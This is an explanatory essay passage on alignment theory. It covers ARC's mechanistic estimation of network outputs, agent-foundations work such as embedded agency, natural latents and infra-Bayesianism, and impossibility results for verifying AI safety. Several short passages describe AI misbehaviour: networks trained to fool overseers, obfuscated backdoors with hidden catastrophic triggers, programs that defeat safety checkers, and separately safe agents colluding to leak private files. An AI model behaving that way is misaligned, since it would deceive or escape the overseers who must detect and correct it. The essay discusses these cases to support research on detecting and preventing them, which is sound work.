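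For example, suppose two neurons in a tiny network receive the sums 3x₁ + 4x₂ and 4x₁ + 3x₂. Each sum has an average of 0 and a variance of 3² + 4² = 25, and their covariance is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24. Applying ReLU to a bell curve centred on zero gives an average of about 0.4 times the curve's standard deviation. The standard deviation of each sum is 5, so we can calculate that each neuron's average output is about 2 without running the network.

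A neuron in the next layer then subtracts the second output from the first and applies ReLU to the difference. If we track only averages and variances, and so treat the two neurons as independent, the same rule gives an average output of 1.65. If we also track their covariance, we get 0.39. The true average is 0.28. Most of the original error came from ignoring that the two neurons share their inputs. The rest comes from treating the difference as if it followed a bell curve, and higher-order cumulants can help correct this.

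There are too many cumulants to compute them all. For a layer of 256 neurons, the table of second-order cumulants has 65,536 entries and the third-order table has almost 17 million. The algorithm therefore stops at some order K, which it raises when more accuracy is required.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that an algorithm can estimate a wide random network's expected output faster than sampling. For a network with n neurons in each layer, their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error proportional to ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε², since each run takes about n² steps. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and an ε² no larger than a constant multiple of 1/n². The error is averaged over random weights, so the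 algorithm may do badly on some particular network.

Beating sampling required details that the 2022 version lacked. In a wide random network, the covariance between two different neurons is small, typically around 1/√n, but each neuron's own variance is not. Errors in terms that involve the same neuron several times therefore don't shrink as the network gets wider, so the algorithm has to calculate these terms more carefully. When Wu and colleagues removed this adjustment and a related one, the mean squared error stopped falling with width. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* credits the discovery of such details to the goal of outperforming sampling.

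In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the best algorithms outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code does less well in elapsed time, because it spends most of its time on operations that make up a small part of the count.

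The advantage was greatest for rare events, which matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate the probability that a neuron's input would exceed a high threshold, with about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% even for probabilities a hundred times smaller, about 1 in 570,000.

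### A contest with deeper networks

In late May 2026 the Alignment Research Center and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these methods, beginning with a warm-up round. Entrants submit an algorithm that receives a random network's weights and estimates its average outputs within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. Entrants may use sampling, but in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* the organizers strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

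The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, which closed on October 17, the organizers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

This should help if, as Wu and colleagues conjecture, the error relative to the variance of the network's output is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. L/n falls from 1/8 in the first phase to 1/64 in the second, so with third-order cumulants (K = 3) the bound falls by a factor of 512. The change may lead to better algorithms, but the first phase is still evidence that depth is a serious weakness. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic estimator can match sampling as the number of layers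 grows without limit.

### Several problems with one form

The Center had also worked on problems simpler than neural networks, and several turned out to have the same form. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, the researchers write them all as the average over x of a product

F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) · … · F(c_k, x),

where c₁ to c_k are random. Different choices of F give different problems:

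- Half-spaces: each c is a plane through the origin with one side marked, x is a random direction, and F is 1 if x points to the marked side. The average is the share of directions on the marked side of every plane.
- Random formulas: each c is a clause with three literals, x is a true-or-false assignment, and F is 1 if x makes the clause true. The average is the share of assignments that satisfy the whole formula.
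- Permanents: each c is one row of a square table of 0s and 1s, x is a random pairing of rows with columns, and F is the entry where the row meets its column. The average is the share of pairings that pick out only 1s.

The researchers multiply in one factor at a time and simplify the result after each step to keep it manageable. For half-spaces, they replace the product so far with its best approximation by a polynomial of limited degree. In general, they don't know the remaining factors, but they know the distribution those factors come from. They use that distribution to calculate which parts of the current product are likely to affect the final average, and discard the rest.

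The methods match or outperform sampling for half-spaces and random formulas, up to logarithmic factors. They are further behind for permanents of tables of 0s and 1s. In 2025 the Center listed permanents of tables of 1s and −1s among its solved problems, but it later found that matching sampling there is trivial because the permanent's terms are uncorrelated.

This generalization is useful because it is fairly narrow, like Pólya's "two linear equations and one quadratic". The problems it covers share a form that suggests a method, while "any computation" is too broad to suggest one. Each new problem still takes some work, and the researchers have mostly succeeded where F and the random choices are highly symmetric.

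### Trained networks

The networks and products above are random, but the models people worry about are trained. Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because their neurons' values stay close to a bell curve, so a few low-order corrections are enough. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would need a list of them as input.

Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees no longer held once the weights started to change.

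The Center compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts with random weights. The induction step would be a procedure that updates the explanation each time training adjusts the weights. By late 2025, the researchers had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the Center doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which the explanation depends on identifying structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

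The principle also assumes that we can write down the distribution of x, which is a problem for real inputs. Nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework. The Center is willing to learn such facts from samples. It reasons that training may have shaped the network to fool its overseers, but nothing similar has shaped the questions people ask.

### Programs that hide how they work

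Cryptography suggests that no efficient method can explain every finished network. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs without changing what they do, is possible. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no polynomial-time observer can tell which of them a scrambled version came from.

So even if the original program had a simple structure, there may be no practical way to recover that structure from the scrambled code. A neural network is also a program, so someone could in principle scramble one in the same way. With suitable cryptography, they could also hide a password that triggers catastrophic behaviour, and no efficient test of the weights would distinguish the network from a harmless one.

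This doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, which in its original form is only the claim that an explanation exists. The obstacle is in finding that explanation from the weights alone. The Center therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears. This version of the problem excludes networks of unknown origin, which have no such record, but it gives the solver more information about each network it still covers.

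Whether that is enough depends on how hard explanations are to find. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), written when he came back to lead the Center, Christiano writes that it is very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. The plan to explain networks during training requires the second claim to be true. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of learning this within 6 to 12 months.

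### A stronger conjecture that failed

The matching sampling principle still isn't a precise mathematical statement, because nobody has defined "mechanistic". In 2026 the Center tried to get around this with a stronger conjecture. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes the conjecture and its failure.

If a single sample has variance V, the average of N samples has an expected squared error of V/N. Adding up these errors for one sample, two samples, three samples and so on gives

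V · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …),

which grows without limit. The new conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this total finite. To do so, its error has to fall slightly faster than sampling's, by roughly a logarithmic factor.

A finite total is a purely formal property. If mechanistic estimators could always have a finite total, researchers might find them without first defining "mechanistic", by having AI systems search for any estimator with that property. Hilton and colleagues found estimators with finite totals for several problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random formula.

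After about six months of work, Hilton and colleagues were about to publish when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked in Lean. It disproves one version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false, though a full disproof may need an extra assumption from complexity theory. They are confident that the counterexample reveals a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the wording, and that it doesn't refute the matching sampling principle.

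The conjecture was an over-generalization, since it held for several problems but not for all. It was also an imperfect substitute for the original question. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points more evenly than chance would, often beat random sampling by a similar margin, but they still assume that unseen inputs resemble seen ones. Searching for estimators with a finite total could therefore have led the Center to the kind of methods it was trying to avoid.

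Hilton and colleagues call the project, which took about a person-year, a strategic mistake even given what they knew at the start, mainly because they should have expected that AI systems would soon be able to settle such a precisely stated problem. They have since put more effort into conceptual work, where people have to judge case by case whether an estimator is mechanistic because the term has no definition.

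## Building a general theory of agents

The Alignment Research Center widened its question from one network to every computation, and other researchers have widened theirs from particular AI systems to all agents. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy defines an agent as a system that has goals, learns models of the world it is part of, and uses those models to make long-term plans. This definition covers people, AI systems that nobody has built yet, and any aliens that exist. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Petillo that "the broadest generality is just the correct level of abstraction" for asking what it means for a system to be aligned.

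The main reason to build a general theory of agents is that nobody knows which algorithms will run the most dangerous AI. A theorem about one architecture may be obsolete when the next one arrives, but a theorem about all agents would still hold. Kosoy compares such a theory to thermodynamics, whose concepts of heat, work and entropy help engineers think about any engine, even when they don't calculate anything.

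A general theory may also be simpler than a full account of any one case. Kosoy points out that a general theory of planets should be simpler than a detailed description of the Earth. A theory of agents could likewise leave out the evolutionary accidents that complicate the human brain, much as Pólya's solution left out the faces of the octahedron.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 overview of one such research programme, goes further. It argues that if we don't understand some aspect of agency, an AI without it is probably too weak to protect people from dangerous AI, and an AI that has it for reasons we can't explain is probably misaligned. This assumes that alignment is such a small target that developers are likely to miss it if they leave anything unexplained. Paul Christiano has denied something close to this. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*,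 he replied to Yudkowsky that misalignment "isn't a thing that magically happens" but the result of specific optimization pressures. If so, developers could try to avoid those pressures without first understanding everything about agency.

### An agent inside its own world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is also made of the same material as everything else, so things in the world can copy, alter or damage her.

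AIXI, Hutter's agent with unlimited computing power, is like Alexei. It is uncomputable but considers only computable hypotheses, so none of them describes a world that contains an AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to turn the usual complaints about this into theorems, using a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

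Demski and Garrabrant divide the study of agents like Emmy into four connected problems:

- Decision theory: how can an agent compare its options when its choice is just another fact about the world?
- Embedded world-models: how can it learn when the true world is too big to be one of its hypotheses?
- Robust delegation: how can it build a more intelligent successor that still serves its goals? The Löbian obstacle belongs here.
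- Subsystem alignment: how can it stop its own parts from working against it? A subprogram assigned to make money might propose plans that destroy the world to make more.

The first of these creates problems even in a trivial choice. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and the rules of its world. It looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

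Surprisingly, the agent takes the $5 if it searches for long enough. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. So is the second half, because logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false.
3. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.
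4. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical mistake, and more thinking wouldn't help. Using probabilities instead of proofs leads to a different problem. If the agent is certain it won't take the $10, that action has probability zero, and working out what would follow from it means dividing zero by zero. Alexei doesn't have this problem, because a game gives a definite output for every button he could press. Emmy needs an account of what would happen if she did something she isn't going to do, and Demski and Garrabrant don't know of a satisfactory one.

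Nobody builds AI products that choose by searching for proofs about themselves, so engineers haven't run into this fault. The example is more useful for testing theories of rational choice, since any theory that recommends the $5 is flawed.

### Concepts that another mind must share

The diamond problem was hard partly because an AI might describe the world without anything like our concept of a diamond. John Wentworth and David Lorell study the conditions under which two agents must share a concept, regardless of what else is in their minds.

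Their theory concerns latent variables, quantities that appear in a model but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. The agents may use different latent variables, but each agent's latent has to account for every connection between X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

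- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, learning X₁ doesn't help to predict X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone determines Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

For example, suppose a factory makes pairs of gloves, each pair either red or blue, and stamps a random serial number on every glove. It packs the two gloves of a pair in separate boxes, and X₁ and X₂ are what we find in the boxes. The pair's colour is a natural latent because we can read it off either glove, and once we know it, nothing else about one glove helps us predict the other.

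Another agent might use a clumsier latent, such as the colour and serial number of the first glove. This also accounts for the connection between the boxes, but only because it includes the colour. The serial number alone would not explain why the colours match.

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines every latent that satisfies redundancy. In the exact case, the proof is short. Given the value of the mediating latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. The mediating latent therefore determines their common value.

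So if one agent's latent is natural, the other agent's latent determines it. The second theorem is that only natural latents have this guarantee. The other agent could use either X₁ or X₂ as its latent, since each trivially accounts for the connection. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, the first agent's latent must be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorems also hold approximately, which matters because few real concepts meet the conditions exactly. Suppose we flip a coin in two batches of 1,000, with every possible bias equally likely beforehand. We can nearly always tell from the second batch whether the first had more heads or tails. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, mostly because of coins that are almost fair. Since the batches are related only through the coin's bias, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines whether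 the first batch had more heads or tails to within about 0.12 bits.

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose each day is wet or dry in two neighbouring towns, and their weather matches on 80% of days. Neither town's weather determines the other's, so the only thing we can work out with certainty from either town alone is a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why their weather usually matches.

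In the vault example, the theorem would mean that if "the diamond is in the room" is a natural latent over suitable observations, any predictor that fully accounts for those observations contains the answer in some form. The theorem doesn't provide the reporter, the function that extracts the answer, which may be hard to find or slow to compute. It also requires people and the predictor to make the same predictions, but their predictions may differ when the predictor knows a thief has tampered with the camera.

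### Do separately trained networks agree?

Natural latents would matter more if real minds tended to use them. Wentworth and Lorell expect this because a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for a connection between other variables, so a system that can pass along only limited information benefits from using it. They also point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so babies must already have most of the candidate meanings in mind.

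The evidence they cite about AI is that some networks appear to contain representations of human concepts and that engineers have successfully merged networks. Merging is weaker evidence than it looks, because the merged networks are usually versions of one original model. A better test is a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, which compared how separately trained networks judge the similarity of the same inputs. More capable networks agreed more, even when one was trained on images and the other on text. But the agreement between image and text networks reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong or weak.

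Separately trained networks seem to form partly similar concepts. This could be because the world has natural latents, or because developers train similar architectures on similar data. Broad similarity also doesn't guarantee a match on the few concepts that matter most for alignment, such as deception or consent.

### Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda starts from AIXI and tries to fix its defects one at a time. AIXI is uncomputable, and its goals concern only its own observations. It also treats its own viewpoint as special, favoring simple laws for what it will observe over simple laws of physics. Finally, it does well only on average over many possible worlds, but we would like a guarantee about the one we live in.

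Such guarantees usually limit an agent's regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. No agent can have low regret in every environment. Suppose that in one world action A leads to a reward of 1 forever and action B to a reward of −1 forever, while in another world the two are reversed. Whichever action the agent takes first, it will be stuck with a reward of −1 in one of these worlds. Learning can also be impractically slow, even in a simple environment without such traps. If the reward depends on entering a password of 40 binary digits, the agent needs more than 500 billion attempts on average.

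Another difficulty is that an agent smaller than its world can't include the true world among its hypotheses. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for this situation. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify some probabilities and leave others unspecified, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward. It can therefore use a partial description of the world, such as one that covers the weather but not other people.

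The hard part was updating on evidence. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 70 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it's yellow, we win $1. If it isn't, they tell us so, and we win $1 if we correctly guess whether it's red or black.

If we plan ahead, we should guess black, because that plan wins with all 70 black and yellow balls, whatever their proportions. Planning to guess red might win with only 30. Then we learn that the ball isn't yellow. If we remove the yellow balls and consider the worst case again, red has at least a 30% chance while black might have none, so we would switch to red and abandon the better plan.

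The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this reversal by remembering what each possibility would have paid if the ball had been yellow. In general, it evaluates a reward f by

the minimum, over all admissible (λ, μ, b), of λ · E_μ[f] + b,

where μ is a probability distribution, λ is its weight, and b is the expected reward from outcomes that the evidence has ruled out. With Y yellow balls, b is Y/100. Guessing red is then worth 0.30 + Y/100, which could be as low as 0.30. Guessing black is worth (70 − Y)/100 + Y/100 = 0.70 for every Y, so we keep to the plan. (The full rule also rescales these values, which doesn't change the choice.)

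In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind. In an environment with some probabilities unspecified, its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard learning agents. It also did better on Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000. Standard decision procedures do poorly because the opaque box's contents depend on what kind of agent is choosing, but the infra-Bayesian agent learns to take only the opaque box.

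These are very small problems, in which the agent's actions don't change the state of its world. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the theoretical guarantees to a much broader class of decisions. Both results still require choosing the set of possibilities well. If the set is too narrow, the guarantee may not cover the real world, and if it's too wide, the worst case may be so bad that every action looks equally poor.

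### Companies, habits and dogs

Alex Flint has proposed a still wider subject, the alignment of any intelligent system with someone's goals. His examples include a government that establishes property rights to steer an economy, a founder who designs incentives for a company, and a breeder who selects dogs for hunting. Someone who trains himself to turn off the lights when leaving a room is also aligning an intelligent system, his own mind, and he will keep the habit in houses where he hasn't installed a sensor to do it for him. Each case involves an intelligent system, a model of it, a workable statement of the goal, a theory of how interventions affect long-run behaviour, and the practical skill to carry out those interventions.

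Flint uses the comparison mainly to find out what is special about AI. Founders often revise a company's mission as they see what it leads to, but an AI might act too fast for anyone to correct its goal. Legislators can also rely on the people who carry out a law to understand its purpose. Flint concludes that AI alignment stands out because it requires precision at every level. Someone designing an AI from scratch may have to define agency and knowledge, which a legislator regulating a market can leave undefined.

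That conclusion limits how much the wider subject can help, since people in economics and management have worked without the definitions that alignment needs. Flint's five-part description fits every case but doesn't suggest a method, just as "solve any three equations in three unknowns" doesn't. A commenter noted that some techniques on Flint's list, such as having a company work in quick cycles, help with pursuing any goal, including the wrong one.

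### Is there a simple theory to find?

All these programmes assume that agency has a structure simple enough to describe. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute, Richard Ngo named this assumption "realism about rationality" in September 2018. Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in one equation, whereas fitness, though essential to biology, can't be calculated from a few basic traits because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, since human minds and neural networks are both messy.

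Kosoy replied that biologists do study fitness with mathematical models, and that a simple theory of what brains do is possible even if brains are messy. Another participant objected that good algorithms tend to be complicated. The schoolbook way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. A more complicated method takes about n^2.8, and the methods that take about n^2.4 are far more complicated than that. Kosoy answered that if any polynomial running time will do, the simple method is enough. A theory of agents could similarly explain what is achievable without describing the most efficient mind. This is a good answer if we want to know what agents can do in principle, but a weaker one if we want to predict how a particular trained network behaves, since it may well use complicated algorithms.

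Demski doubted that the dispute was about the right thing, and suspected that rejecting realism about rationality would hardly change his view of the research. Researchers can benefit from becoming less confused about agency without believing that a perfect theory of it exists.

Ngo now endorses a view very close to the one he criticized. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment, and vice versa. This view is close to Flint's.

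It is also unclear how anyone would notice that a theory of agents was wrong. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, found it hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to such work. One critic compared the field to string theory, and another replied that experiments are how researchers find out whether their mathematics describes anything real. Theorems can't settle that, because the weather and glove examples both satisfy Wentworth and Lorell's theorems. We can only find out by observation which example the concepts we care about resemble.

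### Working on the AI we have

Christiano argued for starting from "prosaic" AI, meaning AI built from known techniques without new insight into the nature of intelligence. Researchers wouldn't know how to align such a system, and building it might not teach them how. They also can't use the excuse that it's too early to know what powerful AI will look like, because they may already know. Kosoy replies that today's algorithms may not be the ones that matter in the end. The evidence so far favours Christiano's premise, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are still large neural networks descended from the ones he had in mind.

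The two sides also have different goals. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano cares more about aligned systems that can compete with unaligned ones, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency*, was more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow abilities. A theory tied to its own style of AI is much less useful to someone whose aligned systems must compete with AI built in other ways.

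Daniel Dewey made a similar assessment in 2017, when he reviewed MIRI's theoretical research for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His main doubt was whether builders of AI would ever use the results. He thought the theory was unlikely to apply to the first advanced AI systems, and that training AI to reason as people do was a more promising approach. He also noted that few AI researchers had come to support the work. Supporters can answer that logical induction impressed some outside experts and that a new field always has few advocates, but neither point addresses his main doubt.

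Martín Soto objected to treating alignment as one problem, because if the AI can be arbitrarily powerful and we know nothing else about it, we can reject any proposal by supposing that the AI foresees it and finds a way round it. Soto preferred to look for a training method that produces a particular good behaviour in a particular setting. For example, researchers could separate settings in which no single mistake is disastrous from settings in which one is. Each gives them an extra assumption to work with, and solving both would cover every setting.

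Wentworth thinks different settings share a common core, so solving them one by one would mean facing the same difficulty each time. Soto considers whether they share one an empirical question about how alike powerful minds are. Soto's proposal is compatible with very abstract work, since a theorem about low-stakes settings can be as general as one likes in other respects.

### What became of the programmes

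MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky started alone in 2000, spent most of its history looking for a mathematical foundation for alignment. In 2018 it moved much of its effort to new, private research, which it reported two years later had largely failed. By early 2024 it had made policy and public communication its priorities, and that year it closed its agent foundations team, whose members continued independently. Kosoy attributed the change to MIRI's belief that there was no longer time to develop the theory. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. MIRI researchers also drafted a treaty that year to bring about such a halt.

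MIRI's change of course doesn't refute the general approach, since the institute doubted that a theory would be ready in time, not that it would be valuable. Some of its former researchers still pursue the same questions, including Demski, whose 2025 work on agents that trust their later selves falls under robust delegation. But the field remains tiny, and the organizers of a 2026 conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University planned for about 35 people.

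Kosoy wrote in 2023 that the agenda would probably lead to a solution, that no obstacle had yet cast doubt on it, and that most of the work still lay ahead. It was much harder to say whether the solution would come in time. A later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reported that there were still more open problems ready to work on than researchers. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding appeal that raised nothing, Kosoy describes a group of two, Kosoy and Appel, which had spent about $400,000 in the past year and wanted to hire a third person.

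Kosoy told Petillo that AI capable of threatening human survival was probably several decades away, and that if governments delayed it further, developing a theory would be the best use of the extra time. AI has advanced quickly since then, so that estimate now looks optimistic. AI has also begun to prove major theorems, so a programme short of mathematicians may soon need them less, provided that someone can state precisely what has to be proved.

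## When the general problem is impossible and the particular one is not

Stating a general problem precisely sometimes leads to a proof that nobody can solve it, but particular cases can still be solvable. No algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has an integer solution, but anyone can see that x + 1 = 3 has one. Several impossibility results about AI have the same form, and people sometimes misread them as showing that nobody can verify any AI system.

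### Rice's theorem

Most of the results about verification go back to the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm gets this right for every program. As in the proof about gates for self-improving AI, a program can run any proposed algorithm on its own code and then do the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

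In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. "Never deletes a file" is behavioural, while "has fewer than 100 lines" isn't. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property.

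To see why, take the property "never deletes a file". Given any program M and input w, we can write a new program that simulates M on w without outside effects and then deletes a file if the simulation stops. The new program never deletes a file exactly when M runs forever on w. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program never deletes a file would therefore solve the halting problem.

The same argument works for any other non-trivial behavioural property. A program that runs forever and does nothing either has the property or lacks it, and because the property is non-trivial, some program P differs from it in this respect. The new program simulates M on w and then does whatever P does. It behaves like P if M stops and like the do-nothing program if M doesn't. Deciding whether it has the property would therefore again decide whether M stops.

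### Verifying one program

Rice's theorem implies that every proposed algorithm fails on some program. It doesn't imply that some program defeats every algorithm. In fact that can't happen, because for any single program, either the algorithm that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" is correct. What we need is a proof of which answer is right, and for many programs that's easy. Here is one:

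1. Load the number 7.
2. Return it and stop.

Anyone who reads this program can prove that it never deletes a file. Pérez-Acle (2026) points out in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that replacing the 7 in it with other numbers gives infinitely many programs that a checker can recognize by their form and approve.

This distinction is easy to miss. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) concludes from the halting problem that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them", but a computer could easily predict the outcome of the program above. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can evaluate the alignment of an AI able to carry out any computation. But whether one particular AI is safe on all inputs is a single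 question, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. If the AI will carry out any program a user gives it, the answer is clearly no, because some of those programs do harm.

Some individual programs are hard to verify. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle describes a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and does something forbidden if it finds an exception. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. There is no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so a test of any practical length would find nothing wrong. But nobody can certify the program without proving the conjecture, which is an open problem in mathematics that someone may solve.

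The problem can also become impossible again for a single system if we ask about each of its inputs separately. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an AI agent that runs a harmless program on the user's input and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. For some choices of the harmless program, no algorithm can decide for every input whether the agent will reach the dangerous step. But we can tell from the agent's instructions that it's unsafe on some inputs, which is enough reason not to release it.

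### Typical programs and hostile ones

Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Excluding those whose behaviour remained unresolved, about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but running it for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. The impossibility proofs depend on programs designed to defeat the checker, which random programs rarely resemble.

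A time limit makes the problem solvable but doesn't remove these hostile programs. If we only ask whether a program will break a rule within a million steps, a checker can run it for a million steps and see. A faster checker would have to work out the answer from the code. But someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and breaks the rule only if the checker approves it. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act on the verdict within the time limit, the verdict is wrong. So a checker that is always much faster than the time limit must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer.

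Limiting a program's memory doesn't help much either. A program with 100 bits of memory can be in about 10³⁰ states, and may pass through nearly all of them before it breaks a rule. Franco and Gershenson prove that even with limits on an agent's context, values and running time, deciding whether it is safe is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that ideal debate can settle.

### Building from parts already proved safe

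*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to alignment. It assumes we have a judge, a program that decides whether an AI's output is acceptable for a given input. An AI model counts as aligned if the judge accepts its output on every input. This is a non-trivial behavioural property, so no algorithm can decide for every model whether it is aligned.

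Melo and colleagues don't conclude that alignment is impossible. They emphasize the word "arbitrary" and propose that developers build systems they can verify, instead of trying to verify whatever training produces. Developers would start with a few models and operations they have proved safe, and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. That would give them infinitely many systems to choose from, each with a proof of safety. Safety here is an invariant, as in the proposals for chains of AI systems that train their successors.

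A basic neural network is a promising component because it performs a fixed number of operations and so always finishes. If its inputs have a fixed length, we could in principle run it on every input and have the judge check each output. This is hopeless in practice, since even a message of 100 characters, at eight bits each, allows more than 10²⁴⁰ inputs. Using the judge as a filter takes less computation. Whenever the judge rejects an output, the system returns a standard answer that the judge accepts. The combined system is then aligned by construction, and nobody has to verify the network.

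An agent that runs a network in a loop until it decides it has finished might never stop, leaving the judge with no final output to check. In the published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo and colleagues therefore want every AI system to be guaranteed to stop. Developers could add a step counter, or give the system a penalty for running that eventually exceeds any reward it could earn.

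Even if a program always stops, we may not be able to verify its behavior when there is no limit on its inputs. Consider a program that takes an even number above 2 and reports whether it is the sum of two primes. It stops on every input, but we would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture to know whether it always reports "yes".

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is the larger difficulty. Their method assumes a program that can recognize every unacceptable output, and writing it may be most of the work of alignment. A judge that evaluates outputs one at a time could also miss harm that builds up over many of them.

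Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group. For example, one agent might be able to read private files but not send messages, while another can send messages but not read files. Together they can leak the files, though neither could alone. Melo and colleagues' remedy therefore works only for a safety property that still holds when the parts are combined, and they don't provide one for general-purpose AI.

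### What behaviour doesn't reveal

One proposal for alignment is to have an AI work out what people want by watching what they do. Researchers usually make this possible by assuming that people choose the best option, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, which is a reason to generalize the problem and infer someone's preferences without assuming anything about how rational they are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this general problem has no solution.

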